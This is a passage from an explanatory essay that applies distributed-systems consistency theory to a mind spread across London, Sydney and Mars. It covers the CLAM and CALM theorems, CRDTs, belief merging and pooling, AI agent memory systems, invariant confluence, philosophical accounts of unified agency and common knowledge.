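|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal consistency | closed | closed, one lane open | one lane open | one lane open, closed |
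| Causal convergence | closed | closed, one lane open | one lane open | closed, one lane open |

Under causal consistency, each site adds the other's report to the end of its list, and the lists stay different. Under causal convergence, all the sites use one order for writes, so the lists end up the same, but Sydney has to insert "closed" ahead of a report it had already read. Perrin and colleagues show that sites that never wait can't have both causal consistency and causal convergence for every type of item. They add that causal consistency keeps all four session guarantees, while causal convergence loses monotonic reads. *On Verifying Causal Consistency* (2016) finds that neither causal convergence nor the original version of causal consistency for memory implies the other.

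#### Staying with one site

The slogan also omits a condition on availability. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) classes causal consistency as "sticky available", meaning each client must stay with the same server. Eventual consistency is totally available, so clients can make progress at any working server.

Suppose a haulier learns from London's site that the bridge has closed. London's site then fails, and the haulier asks Sydney's site, which is working but has not received the news. Sydney's site can make the haulier wait, or it can answer "open" and break causal consistency. The same problem arises when a thought moves between sites, so to keep causal consistency without delays, a mind should let each train of thought finish where it started.

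### The CLAM theorem

Almeida asks which properties a mind that never waits has to give up. Four seem desirable:

- **Closed past:** a site adds newly arrived operations after those it has already seen, never before them.
- **Local visibility:** a site sees its own operations at once and continues to see them.
- **Arbitration:** all sites put the operations in the same order.
- **Monotonic visibility:** a site that has seen an operation does not lose sight of it.

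The CLAM theorem, named after the initials of the four properties, concerns systems with at least two processes and no limit on message delays. If no operation waits for another process, some histories are impossible to explain with all four properties. The theorem applies to any type of item with some updates that don't make each other redundant, such as two additions to a list.

Suppose London and Mars share an agenda. During a partition, London adds "inspect the bridge" and Mars adds "send a convoy". Each then reads the agenda and sees its own task, as local visibility requires, but can't see the other's. Arbitration must put the two tasks in a single order. If the inspection comes first, Mars must later insert it ahead of the convoy, which violates closed past because Mars has already read an agenda with only the convoy on it. If the convoy comes first, London has the same problem.

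A single belief that holds one value is an exception. When an old write arrives late, the site can act as if it had received the write earlier and already replaced it. Almeida proves that such a belief can even be sequentially consistent without waiting. But beliefs that are each sequentially consistent may not be sequentially consistent together, so the result doesn't extend to a mind with two beliefs.

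These four properties together are weaker than linearizability, so the theorem rules out more than CAP does for the items it covers. Almeida considers monotonic visibility too basic to lose, since a site without it could lose information at random and return different answers when nobody had written anything. That leaves a choice of which of the other three to give up.

#### Giving up one agreed order

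Under causal consistency, each site keeps an orderly memory of its own, but the memories can differ about what came first. London may remember changing a policy before Sydney objected, while Sydney remembers objecting before the change. The two sites would then disagree about whether London had ignored the objection, and no later message would have to settle the disagreement.

For many items, such as a count of lorries that each site only adds to, the order of changes does not affect the result. Almeida calls the combination of causal consistency and convergence "convergent causal consistency". In Almeida's classification, it is the only model that lets sites converge without waiting, rewriting the past or ceasing to see their own acts. But it works only for items whose concurrent changes the sites can combine without agreeing on an order.

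#### Giving up a fixed past

Sites can instead agree on an order afterwards and insert late writes where they belong. Bayou, a storage system for computers with unreliable connections, works this way. When a write arrives late, a site undoes the writes that should follow it, applies the late one and then reapplies the writes it undid.

One of Almeida's examples shows how strange this can be for a mind. Sydney adds "fuel the lorries" to the shared agenda, then removes the first task and gets "fuel the lorries", the only task it sees. Then "inspect the bridge" arrives, which belongs at the front, along with "hire drivers", which belongs after the lorries. When Sydney repeats the operations in the agreed order, its removal takes away the inspection instead. This leaves "fuel the lorries" and "hire drivers" on the agenda, although the lorries have already been fuelled, and nobody will inspect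 the bridge.

The sites would agree about the agenda, but the agenda would no longer match what Sydney had done. A site could limit the damage if it knew which of its memories might still change. *Managing Update Conflicts in Bayou, a Weakly Connected Replicated Storage System*, by Terry, Theimer and colleagues, describes a system that lets programs read data whose conflicts are still unresolved and see the state of the data. Sydney could put off irreversible actions until the order was final, but it would have to wait again.

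#### Giving up sight of one's own acts

In the remaining option, a site applies an operation only once no new operation can be ordered before it. No site ever has to revise its past, and all sites agree on the order. Monotonic prefix consistency works like this when London decides the order. Mars can make a decision at any time, but the decision does not appear in its own replica until London has placed it in the sequence, which takes 20 minutes. During the two-week partition, Mars would not see any of its new decisions, so it might make the same decision thousands of times.

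Mars can regain sight of its own decisions by keeping private notes of them and reading the notes together with the official record. But it then sees its own decisions before it sees others that will come earlier in the agreed order. When those arrive, Mars has to insert them into a past it has already used, so its past is no longer fixed.

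## Merging beliefs after a separation

Suppose the link to Mars fails for a month. On day 3, engineers find a crack in the bridge, and London writes "closed". On day 20, Mars studies the original drawings and writes "open to light lorries". When the link returns on day 30, each site has two beliefs about the bridge. The happened-before relation doesn't order them, because neither site knew of the other's write.

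### Choosing a winner or keeping both

The simplest rule, last-writer-wins, keeps the write with the latest timestamp. Every site then ends up believing "open to light lorries", and the news of the crack disappears. A timestamp shows only when a site wrote, and Mars wrote later while knowing less about the state of the bridge. The merged belief also looks just like one that nobody ever disputed, so nothing in it shows that news was lost.

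A site can instead keep both reports, as in the design by Mahajan and colleagues, but someone then has to choose between them. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Preguiça's (2018) overview of the field, calls an item stored this way a multi-value register.

Concurrent additions to a count need no such choice, but one is needed if a site can also set the count to a fixed number. Suppose the count is 40 when the link fails. London then adds 5, and Mars sets the count to 60 after a stocktake. Preguiça describes two reasonable rules. One ignores additions concurrent with the last reset, which gives 60, and the other includes them, which gives 65. The right answer depends on whether Mars's stocktake covered London's five lorries, and we can't tell that from the order of the writes.

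### Conflict-free replicated data types

An earlier paper with the same title, by Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, 2011), sets out what a merge rule needs if sites are to agree without coordination. Write *x* ⊔ *y* for the result of merging states *x* and *y*. The rule must be:

- **commutative:** *x* ⊔ *y* = *y* ⊔ *x*, so the order in which states arrive does not matter;
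- **associative:** (*x* ⊔ *y*) ⊔ *z* = *x* ⊔ (*y* ⊔ *z*), so it does not matter which sites merge first;
- **idempotent:** *x* ⊔ *x* = *x*, so receiving the same state twice changes nothing.

Mathematicians call such an operation a join. Taking the union of two sets is a join, and so is taking the larger of two numbers. Averaging is not, because it fails the associative rule. Averaging 0 and 4 gives 2, and averaging that with 8 gives 5, but averaging 4 and 8 first gives 6, and averaging that with 0 gives 3.

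A site's own updates must also survive a merge with its earlier state, because otherwise an old message could undo them. An item that meets all these conditions is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT.

Shapiro and colleagues prove that CRDTs have strong eventual consistency. Every write eventually reaches every working site, and any two sites that have received the same writes are already in the same state. Under their definition of ordinary eventual consistency, those two sites might need more time to agree, for example to undo and redo operations as Bayou does. A CRDT also keeps working even if all but one of the sites crash.

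### Merging a list when one site has removed something

Suppose every site starts with the same list of approved routes, which contains the bridge and the tunnel. During the month, London removes the bridge and Mars adds a ferry. Taking the union of the two lists would bring the bridge back, because it is still on Mars's list and London's list doesn't show whether a missing item was removed or never received.

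The remedy is to store additions and removals in two separate sets that only ever grow, and to give each addition its own label:

| | Additions | Removals | Routes on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | bridge-1, tunnel-1 | bridge-1 | tunnel |
| Mars | bridge-1, tunnel-1, ferry-1 | none | bridge, tunnel, ferry |
| Merged | bridge-1, tunnel-1, ferry-1 | bridge-1 | tunnel, ferry |

The merge takes the union of each column of labels, so it is a join. The list then shows every addition that has no matching removal.

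If Mars had checked the bridge during the month and approved it again, it would have made a new addition, bridge-2. London's removal covers only bridge-1, so the bridge would stay on the merged list. This is the add-wins rule. *A Datalog Framework for Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (2026) defines an item as present under this rule if at least one addition of it was not visible to any removal. Preguiça also describes a remove-wins rule, under which the bridge would come off the list, and one that decides by timestamp.

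In a mind, this makes keeping a belief without recording anything different from reaffirming it. If Mars thought hard about the bridge and decided to leave the list alone, the merge would have the same result as if Mars had never thought about the bridge. Mars would have to record its decision for it to affect the merge.

### Agreement without coherence

Strong eventual consistency guarantees that the sites will agree, but the merged result may make no sense. Suppose London decides to rely on the bridge alone, so it approves the bridge again and removes the tunnel. Mars does the reverse. The add-wins rule keeps both routes on the merged list, and the remove-wins rule removes both. Neither rule leaves exactly one route, although each site had chosen exactly one.

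Shapiro and colleagues use the same pattern of operations to show that a CRDT need not be sequentially consistent. Any single sequence of the four operations ends with a removal, so at least one route would be missing, whereas the add-wins result has both.

A merge can also leave every replica with both "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe". In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a mind that drew all the consequences of its beliefs would believe everything.

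Rocha discusses paraconsistent logics, which block the step from a contradiction to every other statement. Some of them allow a statement to be marked as consistent, so that only a contradiction about a marked statement implies everything. Such a logic would let the mind go on reasoning about ferries while its beliefs about the bridge conflicted, though it still wouldn't know whether to send a lorry across. Merging the beliefs also can't undo actions already taken, such as sending out two convoys that have since met on the bridge.

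*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often agreement comes without coherence in practice. One AI agent wrote an outline of a program with gaps in a shared document made of CRDTs, and up to five others filled the gaps while watching each other's edits. Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times each this way and 50 times each with the work done in sequence.

All 600 runs finished without a failed merge. But Pugachev inspected 60 of them by hand and estimated that 5–10% had conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't both be conflict rates if the overall estimate is right. Working in parallel made some tasks up to 21% faster and others up to 39% slower, mostly because the agents wrote far more code. A language model scored the parallel code 25% higher for performance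 but 7.7% lower for quality.

An agent claims a gap by writing its name beside it, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking that its name is still there. Pugachev's proof that two agents can't both succeed assumes that the replicas have converged by then. But the median update took 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty took 200 or more. An agent in London would have to wait 20 minutes to rule out a rival claim from Mars, and during a partition no wait would be long enough.

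### Revising beliefs and merging them

A merge has to take account of what the beliefs mean to produce a coherent result. Logicians distinguish two such problems. In belief change, as *Merging in the Horn fragment* explains, a single set of beliefs changes in response to some input, while in merging, several sets have to become one consistent set.

The best-known theory of belief change comes from a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, and people call it AGM after their initials. Its main postulates for revising a set of beliefs are:

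- The revised set includes the new statement.
- It is consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- If the new statement fits the old beliefs, the revision gives up none of them.
- The result depends on what the new statement means, not on its wording.

These postulates suit London when an engineer reports a crack, but not a reunion, because they always give priority to the new information. If each site revised its beliefs by the other's, London would switch to "open" and Mars to "closed", and they would still disagree.

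Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review methods for combining beliefs from several sources. Their own postulates, from 2002, include constraints, which are conditions that the result must satisfy whatever the sources believe. The main ones are:

- The result satisfies the constraints and is consistent, provided the constraints are.
- If all the sources' beliefs fit together with the constraints, the result keeps all of them.
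- Wording makes no difference.
- When two sources merge, and each satisfies the constraints, the result can't be compatible with one source's beliefs but not the other's.
- If two groups would accept some of the same outcomes when merged separately, merging everyone together gives exactly those shared outcomes.

One method that satisfies all of their postulates chooses the situation that requires the sources to give up the fewest beliefs in total. *On Consensus in Belief Merging* illustrates it with three people's beliefs about a railway station. The same pattern works for the three sites, if Sydney has also been out of contact:

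- London believes that the bridge and the tunnel are closed.
- Sydney believes that the bridge is open and the ferry is not running.
- Mars believes that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running.

For each possible situation, the table counts the beliefs that each site would have to give up:

| Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry | London | Sydney | Mars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | not running | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
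| closed | closed | running | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| closed | open | not running | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| closed | open | running | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| open | closed | not running | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| open | closed | running | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| open | open | not running | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| open | open | running | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The bridge and the tunnel are closed in both of the rows with the lowest totals, so the merged mind believes that and has no opinion about the ferry. A different rule would first minimize the most any one site has to give up. It would choose only the top row, because the second row requires Sydney to give up both of its beliefs.

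This kind of merging is not a join. If London and Mars merged first, they would agree that the bridge and tunnel are closed and the ferry is running. Merging that result with Sydney's beliefs would leave the bridge undecided too, because there would now be one source on each side. The sites can avoid the problem by using a CRDT to collect each site's original beliefs, labelled by site. Every site then applies the same merging rule to the whole collection, so sites with the same collection reach the same conclusion.

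### Voting on each belief

It might seem easier to let the sites vote on one belief at a time. Suppose they all accept that a convoy may leave if and only if the bridge is open and the lorries are ready:

| | Bridge open? | Lorries ready? | Convoy may leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | yes | yes | yes |
| Sydney | yes | no | no |
| Mars | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is incoherent even though every site is coherent. Legal scholars noticed this problem, called the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges, where a majority can accept each element of a claim while a different majority rejects the claim itself.

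In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. When the beliefs include two statements and their conjunction, no rule for combining them can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of coherent and complete views.
- **Anonymity:** all sites count equally.
- **Systematicity:** the same pattern of support has the same effect for every statement.
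- **Collective rationality:** the result is consistent, includes its own logical consequences, and takes a side on every statement.

The table shows why for three sites. "The bridge is open", "the lorries are ready" and "the convoy may not leave" each have the support of two sites, so anonymity and systematicity require the rule to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, and so is rejecting them, because that means believing that the bridge is closed, the lorries are not ready and the convoy may leave.

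A mind can escape by giving up any one of the conditions:

- It can leave some questions undecided. If it believed only what all three sites accept, it would have no opinion about the bridge, the lorries or the convoy.
- It can let one site decide, which gives up anonymity.
- It can give up systematicity by voting only on the bridge and the lorries and then drawing the conclusion. The convoy would leave, although two of the three sites thought it should not.
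- It can rely on the sites' views being similar enough to prevent the paradox. This may be reasonable after an hour apart but less so after a month.

Distance-based merging also gives a coherent result, but the mind still wouldn't know whether to send the convoy. The views of London, Sydney and Mars tie with a total distance of 4 each, while the remaining possibility, that neither condition holds, has a total of 5. The mind would conclude only that the bridge is open or the lorries are ready, or both.

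### Pooling degrees of belief

Sites can also differ in how confident they are. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling raises each site's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, with weights that add up to 1.

Suppose London is 90% confident that the bridge is sound (odds of 9 to 1) and Mars is 50% confident (1 to 1). With equal weights, linear pooling gives 70% and logarithmic pooling gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Then a sensor picks up a noise that is three times as likely if the bridge is unsound. The mind can merge the sites' beliefs before or after taking the noise into account:

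| Method | Merge first | Update first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 44% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 50% | 50% |

Under linear pooling, the mind's final confidence depends on whether the news arrived before or after the reunion. Logarithmic pooling avoids this, but it gives every site a veto. If Mars gave the bridge no chance of being sound, the pooled probability would be zero no matter how confident London was.

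Neither method correctly combines separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both sites started at odds of 1 to 1 and, before the link failed, read the same inspection report, which raised their odds to 4 to 1. During the month, a test in London multiplied London's odds by 3, and an independent test on Mars multiplied Mars's odds by 2. London now has odds of 12 to 1 (92%) and Mars has 8 to 1 (89%). Both kinds of pooling give about 91%, which is lower than London's own confidence even though Mars's test also favoured the bridge.

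Multiplying the two odds gives 96 to 1 (99%), which is too high because it counts the inspection report twice. The sites have to divide by the odds they shared before the separation:

merged odds = London's odds × Mars's odds ÷ shared odds = 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24.

The correct odds are therefore 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the sites simply multiplied their odds and did so again the next day, they would reach 9,216 to 1 without learning anything new.

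Multiplying odds is not idempotent, unlike set union, so the sites would do better to merge their evidence than their conclusions. Each could keep a replicated set of labelled reports and calculate its odds from that set. The inspection report would count once, however many times the sites exchanged it. The sites could still count one error twice if two differently labelled tests had used the same faulty instrument.

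### How AI agents merge their memories

Some recent memory systems for AI agents separate collecting beliefs from choosing between them. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) merges histories by set union and never deletes anything. If the merged history contains two deadlines for one project, it presents them as an explicit conflict. A separate program can pick one for a particular task, or decline to pick, but it can't change the stored history.

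Volkov and colleagues tested this on 282 questions with conflicting facts. When the system had to answer, it was right 97.5% of the time, the same as a memory that kept only the latest fact, because the latest fact was usually correct. When it could decline to answer close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%.

In 50 artificial tasks where agents could check facts before acting, agents that kept conflicting values and could abstain succeeded every time, compared with 60% of the time for agents that kept only one value. But a plain multi-value register did just as well as StateFuse.

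StateFuse also lets a site retract a belief by its content, which helps when the site doesn't know what label another site gave the belief. This worked in all 13 test corrections, while retraction by exact label worked in 10. But by the paper's definition, retracting by content also suppresses every later claim with the same content. A mind that retracted "the bridge is open" couldn't later record that the bridge had reopened, unless it dated its beliefs.

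*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) settles a contradiction as soon as the second belief arrives. The system can keep the latest belief, keep the better supported one, wait for outside confirmation or follow a written policy. If a patient's medication changes from penicillin to amoxicillin in the records, the chosen belief becomes the current one and the rejected belief goes into an audit record, which preserves what the system used to believe.

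Some systems use a language model to choose between conflicting beliefs, and its verdict may change from one run to the next. If the model picks one belief with probability *p*, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. In Wang's tests, systems that ran the model again gave conflicting verdicts in about 17–20% of trials. TOKI stores the first verdict and reuses it, and had no conflicts in 245 trials. All six of the existing agent memories that Wang compared had at least one of three faults: changeable verdicts, loss of the overwritten belief, or conclusions inconsistent with the confidence ratings they were based on.

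Wang tested TOKI's handling of simultaneous writers only on a single machine. Storing one verdict is much harder for separated sites, because when the link to Mars returns, London and Mars could each judge the same contradiction and store different verdicts before hearing from each other. To avoid this, they would have to leave the judging to one site or wait for messages.

Sites may also express the same belief in different words. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) compares each incoming claim with those already in memory by exact content and similarity in meaning, and uses a model to detect contradictions. It then adds the claim, merges it with an existing one, links the two as related, records a conflict or rejects the new claim. In tests, it wrongly merged distinct claims about 1.3% of the time.

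After a network partition, MELD's memories agreed on the status of every claim in all 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 under last-writer-wins. But two contradictory claims can both be "active", and Lovén and colleagues deliberately leave open which is true. The links between claims can also depend on the order in which messages arrived, so sites with the same active claims may link them differently.

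### Does the merged mind continue both parts?

The merging rule affects what becomes of each part. If the part on Earth revises its beliefs using reports from Mars, it carries on and treats the part on Mars as a source of news. If the part on Mars simply copies the replicas in London, it loses its month of thinking. If the two parts merge as equals, the new mind has two predecessors.

Strict identity does not describe the last case well, because if the two parts had become separate minds and both were identical to the merged one, they would have to be identical to each other. In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that when two people fuse, their compatible desires could exist side by side, while incompatible desires of equal strength could cancel out. He also argued that what matters in survival can come in degrees.

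Vector clocks can't measure that degree, because they record only possible influence. A more informative measure would be how many of each part's beliefs, memories and commitments the merged mind keeps and acts on.

For example, the part of the mind on Mars may have promised a haulier on day 21 that light lorries could cross. If the merged mind remembers making the promise, and either keeps it or explains to the haulier why the crack makes that impossible, it continues the part on Mars in an important respect. If the promise is only in an audit record that the merged mind never consults, there is much less reason to say that it does.

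## Which consistency level coherent agency needs

Merging rules cannot resolve some disagreements. Suppose London and Mars each promise the last slot on the bridge to a different haulier during their month apart. When the link returns, they can merge their records of the two promises, but the mind can keep only one promise. If each site had spent the month recording the weather instead, they could have merged all their records without loss.

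The rule that no two hauliers hold the same slot is an invariant, a condition that must be true across the whole system. The weather records have no such condition. The consistency level a mind needs to act coherently therefore depends on which invariants it has to keep and which actions at its sites could break them.

### Conclusions that new facts never overturn

In 2010 the computer scientist Joseph Hellerstein conjectured that machines need to coordinate only when new information could make them withdraw a conclusion. Ameloot and colleagues later proved this for database queries. The result is the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", which Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain for a wider audience. A program *P* is monotonic if, for any sets of facts *S* and *T*,

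*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

A program is monotonic if more facts can add to its conclusions but never remove any. By the CALM theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here has yet another meaning, that the final conclusions are the same whatever order the facts arrive in.

Suppose London's convoy is waiting for Sydney's to leave the tunnel, while Sydney's is waiting for London's to leave the bridge. A site that learns both facts can conclude that the convoys are stuck, and no news about other convoys will change that as long as neither gives up waiting. But before a site can scrap a lorry on the grounds that no plan needs it, the site has to know about every plan, because a single plan on Mars could need it. Hellerstein and Alvaro use the computing versions of these problems, which are detecting deadlocks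 and deleting data that nothing refers to.

The harder half of the proof has to distinguish coordination from messages that only deliver data. Ameloot and colleagues counted a message as coordination if the program would need it however the facts were distributed, even with all of them on one machine. If London happened to store every plan, it would still have to check with Sydney and Mars for others before scrapping the lorry, but it could detect the stuck convoys without contacting anyone.

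This half also depends on timing. According to *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014), it fails for machines that broadcast to one another in synchronized rounds, because if a machine has received nothing by the end of a round, nothing was sent. The link to Mars has a fixed delay, so while it works, London can draw the same conclusion from silence. By 12:10 London has received every plan that Mars announced before noon. If the sites had agreed that nobody could claim the lorry after noon, and no claim had arrived by 12:10, London could scrap it without asking, though it would still have waited 10 minutes.

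Many decisions have several acceptable outcomes. The convoy could use the bridge or the tunnel, as long as London and Sydney don't choose differently. Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* (2026) extends the theorem to such cases. He calls a decision a commitment if it rules out a possibility that isn't included in any of those remaining. In his example, three people vote for *a* or *b*, and the first two votes are split. An official can announce "no winner yet" without coordination, because the final result will only add to that. But announcing "no winner" as the final result excludes the third vote.

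The same belief may or may not need coordination, therefore, depending on how the mind treats it. Later news can't contradict "Nobody has reported a crack so far", but it could contradict "The bridge is sound, so stop checking". Hellerstein also notes that a commitment needs no messages if only one participant can make it, as when a voter fills in their own ballot.

### Conditions that survive a merge

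In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014), Bailis, Fekete and colleagues asked when sites can protect an invariant without coordinating. Suppose several sites start from the same valid state, and each makes only changes that keep the invariant true in its own replica. The changes are invariant confluent if merging the results always gives another valid state.

Bailis and colleagues prove that the sites can, without coordination, keep the invariant true everywhere, answer every request and converge if and only if the changes are invariant confluent. The proof that this condition is necessary resembles the proof of the CAP theorem, except that the sites on opposite sides of the partition each make a change that is safe by itself.

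Whether changes pass often depends on small details. Suppose the bridge has a rota with two guards. If the rule is that no name appears twice, London and Sydney can both remove guards freely. But if someone must always be on duty, each site might remove a different guard and leave nobody. Similarly, the two sites can't both choose convoy number 7, but each can safely take any unused number from its own range.

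In practice, many invariants are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues found that ten of the twelve invariants in TPC-C, a standard test that imitates a wholesaler processing orders, have this property. On 200 servers, their prototype avoided waiting between servers and handled 25 times as many orders as the best previous result. By contrast, they calculated that coordination between Virginia and Oregon limits conflicting operations to about 12 a second. If each conflicting change had to wait for a round trip to Mars, the mind could make only 72 a day.

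### A test, and a budget of 100

Together the two results give a test that anyone can apply to an item in a mind:

1. State the condition that must hold over the whole mind.
2. Imagine that all the sites start from the same state, that each makes any changes its own replica allows, and that they then merge. If the result can break the condition, the sites must either coordinate or agree in advance on what each may do.
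3. Check whether a site will treat a conclusion as final when later news could overturn it. If so, it must first make sure that no such news is on its way.

The second step has to include all the sites. If three sites share a budget of 100 and each spends 40, any two of them are within the limit, but all three together spend 120. The test also covers only the conditions someone has stated, and a mind probably relies on many that nobody has.

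Suppose two sites, London and Sydney, each read that 100 remains and spend 60 before learning of the other's spending. Causal consistency allows both spends, as it did with the couple's joint account, and the merged record shows 120 spent. Making each read and write linearizable would not prevent this, just as it did not prevent the double-booked slot. The sites need a single linearizable operation, "spend 60 if at least 60 remains", which would let one of them spend and refuse the other.

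Alternatively, they can split the budget 50/50 in advance. Each site then checks only its own spending, and the total can't exceed 100 even if they never exchange another message. If London needs to spend 60, it can ask Sydney for 10 more. Sydney lowers its own limit to 40 before sending the allowance. If that message gets lost, nobody can use the 10, but the mind still doesn't overspend.

The split moves the coordination to an earlier time, when it may be much easier. Afterwards each site has to keep its own tally in order, but its replica of the other's tally can be arbitrarily stale. The split also makes spending less flexible, because London still has to stop at 50 during a partition even if Sydney spends nothing.

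*Global Coherence* (Heng 2026) gives a related test for a single decision. A site can guarantee a valid action exactly when some action is valid in all the situations it can't tell apart. Spending 50 passes because it is valid whatever the other site has done. If there are *k* such situations and no action is valid in more than one of them, even choosing at random can't guarantee more than a 1/*k* chance of acting validly.

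Longer reasoning doesn't make up for a missing fact. In 40 tasks where a hidden event left three possible answers, the language model gpt-6-sol was right 12 to 17 times, however long it reasoned. When it was given one sentence stating the missing fact, it was right all 40 times.

### Evidence, plans, promises and choices

| Item | Condition | Can separate changes break it? | What the sites need |
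|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered evidence | no report disappears | no | eventual consistency, with a merge that keeps every report |
| "Nobody needs this lorry" | it is true of every site | yes | word from every site |
| A plan that uses one site's own means | each step arrives with its purpose | no | causal consistency |
| Plans that use the same means | the mind can carry out all of them | yes | coordination, or a division of the means |
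| A promise to do something | some site does it | no, if the means are set aside | a record that reaches that site in time |
| A promise not to do something | no site does it | yes | notice to every site before the promise takes effect |
| An exclusive choice | the mind takes only one option | yes | one owner, or a linearizable check-and-claim |

A promise to refrain differs from a promise to act because it binds every site. If London promises at noon that the mind won't use the tunnel, Mars can break the promise at 12:05 without having heard of it. London could instead promise that the mind will stay out of the tunnel from 12:10, if the link is certain to work.

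An item can also move from one row to another. The survey *Always-On Agents* warns that a stored preference can silently determine the details of an action. A stale preference for the tunnel is harmless unless a site uses it to claim the last slot there.

### What philosophers ask of one agent

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), holds that a person's plans should be possible to carry out together, given what the person believes, and should include the means to their ends. Desires don't have to meet these demands. For example, someone may want to spend the same evening in two places but can't rationally plan to.

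Causal consistency helps with means and ends, because a site that sees the order for fuel also sees the convoy it is for. But it doesn't make separate plans compatible. If London schedules a convoy for three o'clock and Sydney schedules repainting of the bridge then, each plan fits everything its own site knows. The sites can fix this if they notice before three, so for plans made well in advance, convergence before the deadline may be enough. Bratman also stresses that plans start out partial and are filled in over time. A mind could agree on an outline and let each site fill in the part that uses its own means, much as it split the budget.

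Christine Korsgaard gives a practical reason for unity in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989). A person has only one body, so she has to choose one action when her motives conflict. A mind spread across several places doesn't always have to choose, because the part in London can turn lorries away while the part on Mars repairs a vehicle. It does have to choose when both parts need the same slot.

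In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds that an action must come from the agent as a whole, not from something at work inside it. She compares the self to a city with a constitution, which acts when its officials follow the proper procedure. Similarly, a site that spends within its quota could act for the whole mind without involving every other site, and so without waiting for Mars. The sites would have to coordinate when they changed the constitution, but not each time they acted under it.

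On a strict reading, Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) gives the most demanding account. For Rovane, an agent is a single rational point of view from which someone resolves contradictions, ranks preferences and decides what is best all things considered. One more consideration could overturn such a verdict, as with the decision to scrap the lorry. A site could reach a final verdict only if it could establish that nothing relevant was still on its way.

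However, Rovane requires a commitment to this kind of unity, not complete success. Sites could honour that commitment by continuing to exchange reasons and resolving the conflicts they find, which causal consistency with convergence would support. Even with perfectly matching replicas, London and Mars would not be one agent if each treated the other's reasons as facts about somebody else.

### Minds in fragments

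Other philosophers doubt that ordinary people have a single coherent set of beliefs. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were split into fragments, each consistent, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

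Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe such a mind by listing which information is available for which task. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Andy Egan argues in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can be useful even for a mind with unlimited processing power. If a mind automatically believes what it senses and only checks it later, a false belief does less damage when it stays in one fragment. By the same reasoning, it might be better for Mars not to accept every report from London immediately.

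None of these philosophers was writing about replicas, so the levels here are a translation:

| Account | What it asks for | Consistency level |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | plans that fit together and include their means | causal consistency, plus coordination where plans use the same means |
| Korsgaard | actions that belong to the whole agent | coordination on the constitution and on shared means |
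| Rovane, strict reading | verdicts that take everything into account | serializability across everything relevant |
| Rovane, commitment only | a continuing effort to resolve conflicts | causal consistency with convergence |
| Lewis, Egan, Elga and Rayo | coherence within each fragment | a strong level within a site, and none between sites |

If people are agents and Lewis is right about them, linearizable beliefs can't be a requirement for agency. But a person's fragments share one body, and usually only one guides it at a time, which prevents many conflicts. London and Mars, by contrast, can act on their separate beliefs at the same time. Fragmentation may excuse their disagreement about the bridge, but it doesn't keep them from promising the same slot twice.

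### Acting at the same moment

Some actions need more than any of these levels provides. Suppose London and Sydney control the barriers at opposite ends of the bridge and must lift both at exactly the same time. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that this requires common knowledge. Everyone must know that the barriers are going up, know that everyone knows it, know that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

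The sites can never gain it over a link that may lose messages. Assume that they don't lift the barriers if no messages get through, and take the run in which they lift them after the fewest messages have arrived. The site that sent the last message can't tell whether the message arrived, so it would have lifted its barrier even if the message had been lost. The other site would then have had to lift its barrier too. Both barriers would therefore have been lifted after one fewer message, which contradicts the choice of this run as the one with the fewest.

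This is the Two Generals problem again, but the difficulty remains even if every message is sure to arrive. Common knowledge has to begin at every site at once, and if delays vary even slightly, no site knows exactly when the others have heard. Under causal order, Sydney learns only that London's decision came first. Linearizability doesn't help either, because although a write appears to take effect at one instant, the sites learn of it at different times.

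Perfectly synchronized clocks and a known limit on delay do make common knowledge possible. While the link works without fail, London can tell Mars at noon to act at 12:10. For less favourable conditions, Halpern and Moses define weaker substitutes:

- With **ε-common knowledge**, all sites come to know something within a period of length ε, which is enough for actions that have to happen within ε of each other.
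- With **eventual common knowledge**, every site comes to know it sooner or later, which is enough if each only has to act at some point.
- With **timestamped common knowledge**, each site knows it when its own clock shows an agreed time, so their actions are as close together as their clocks.

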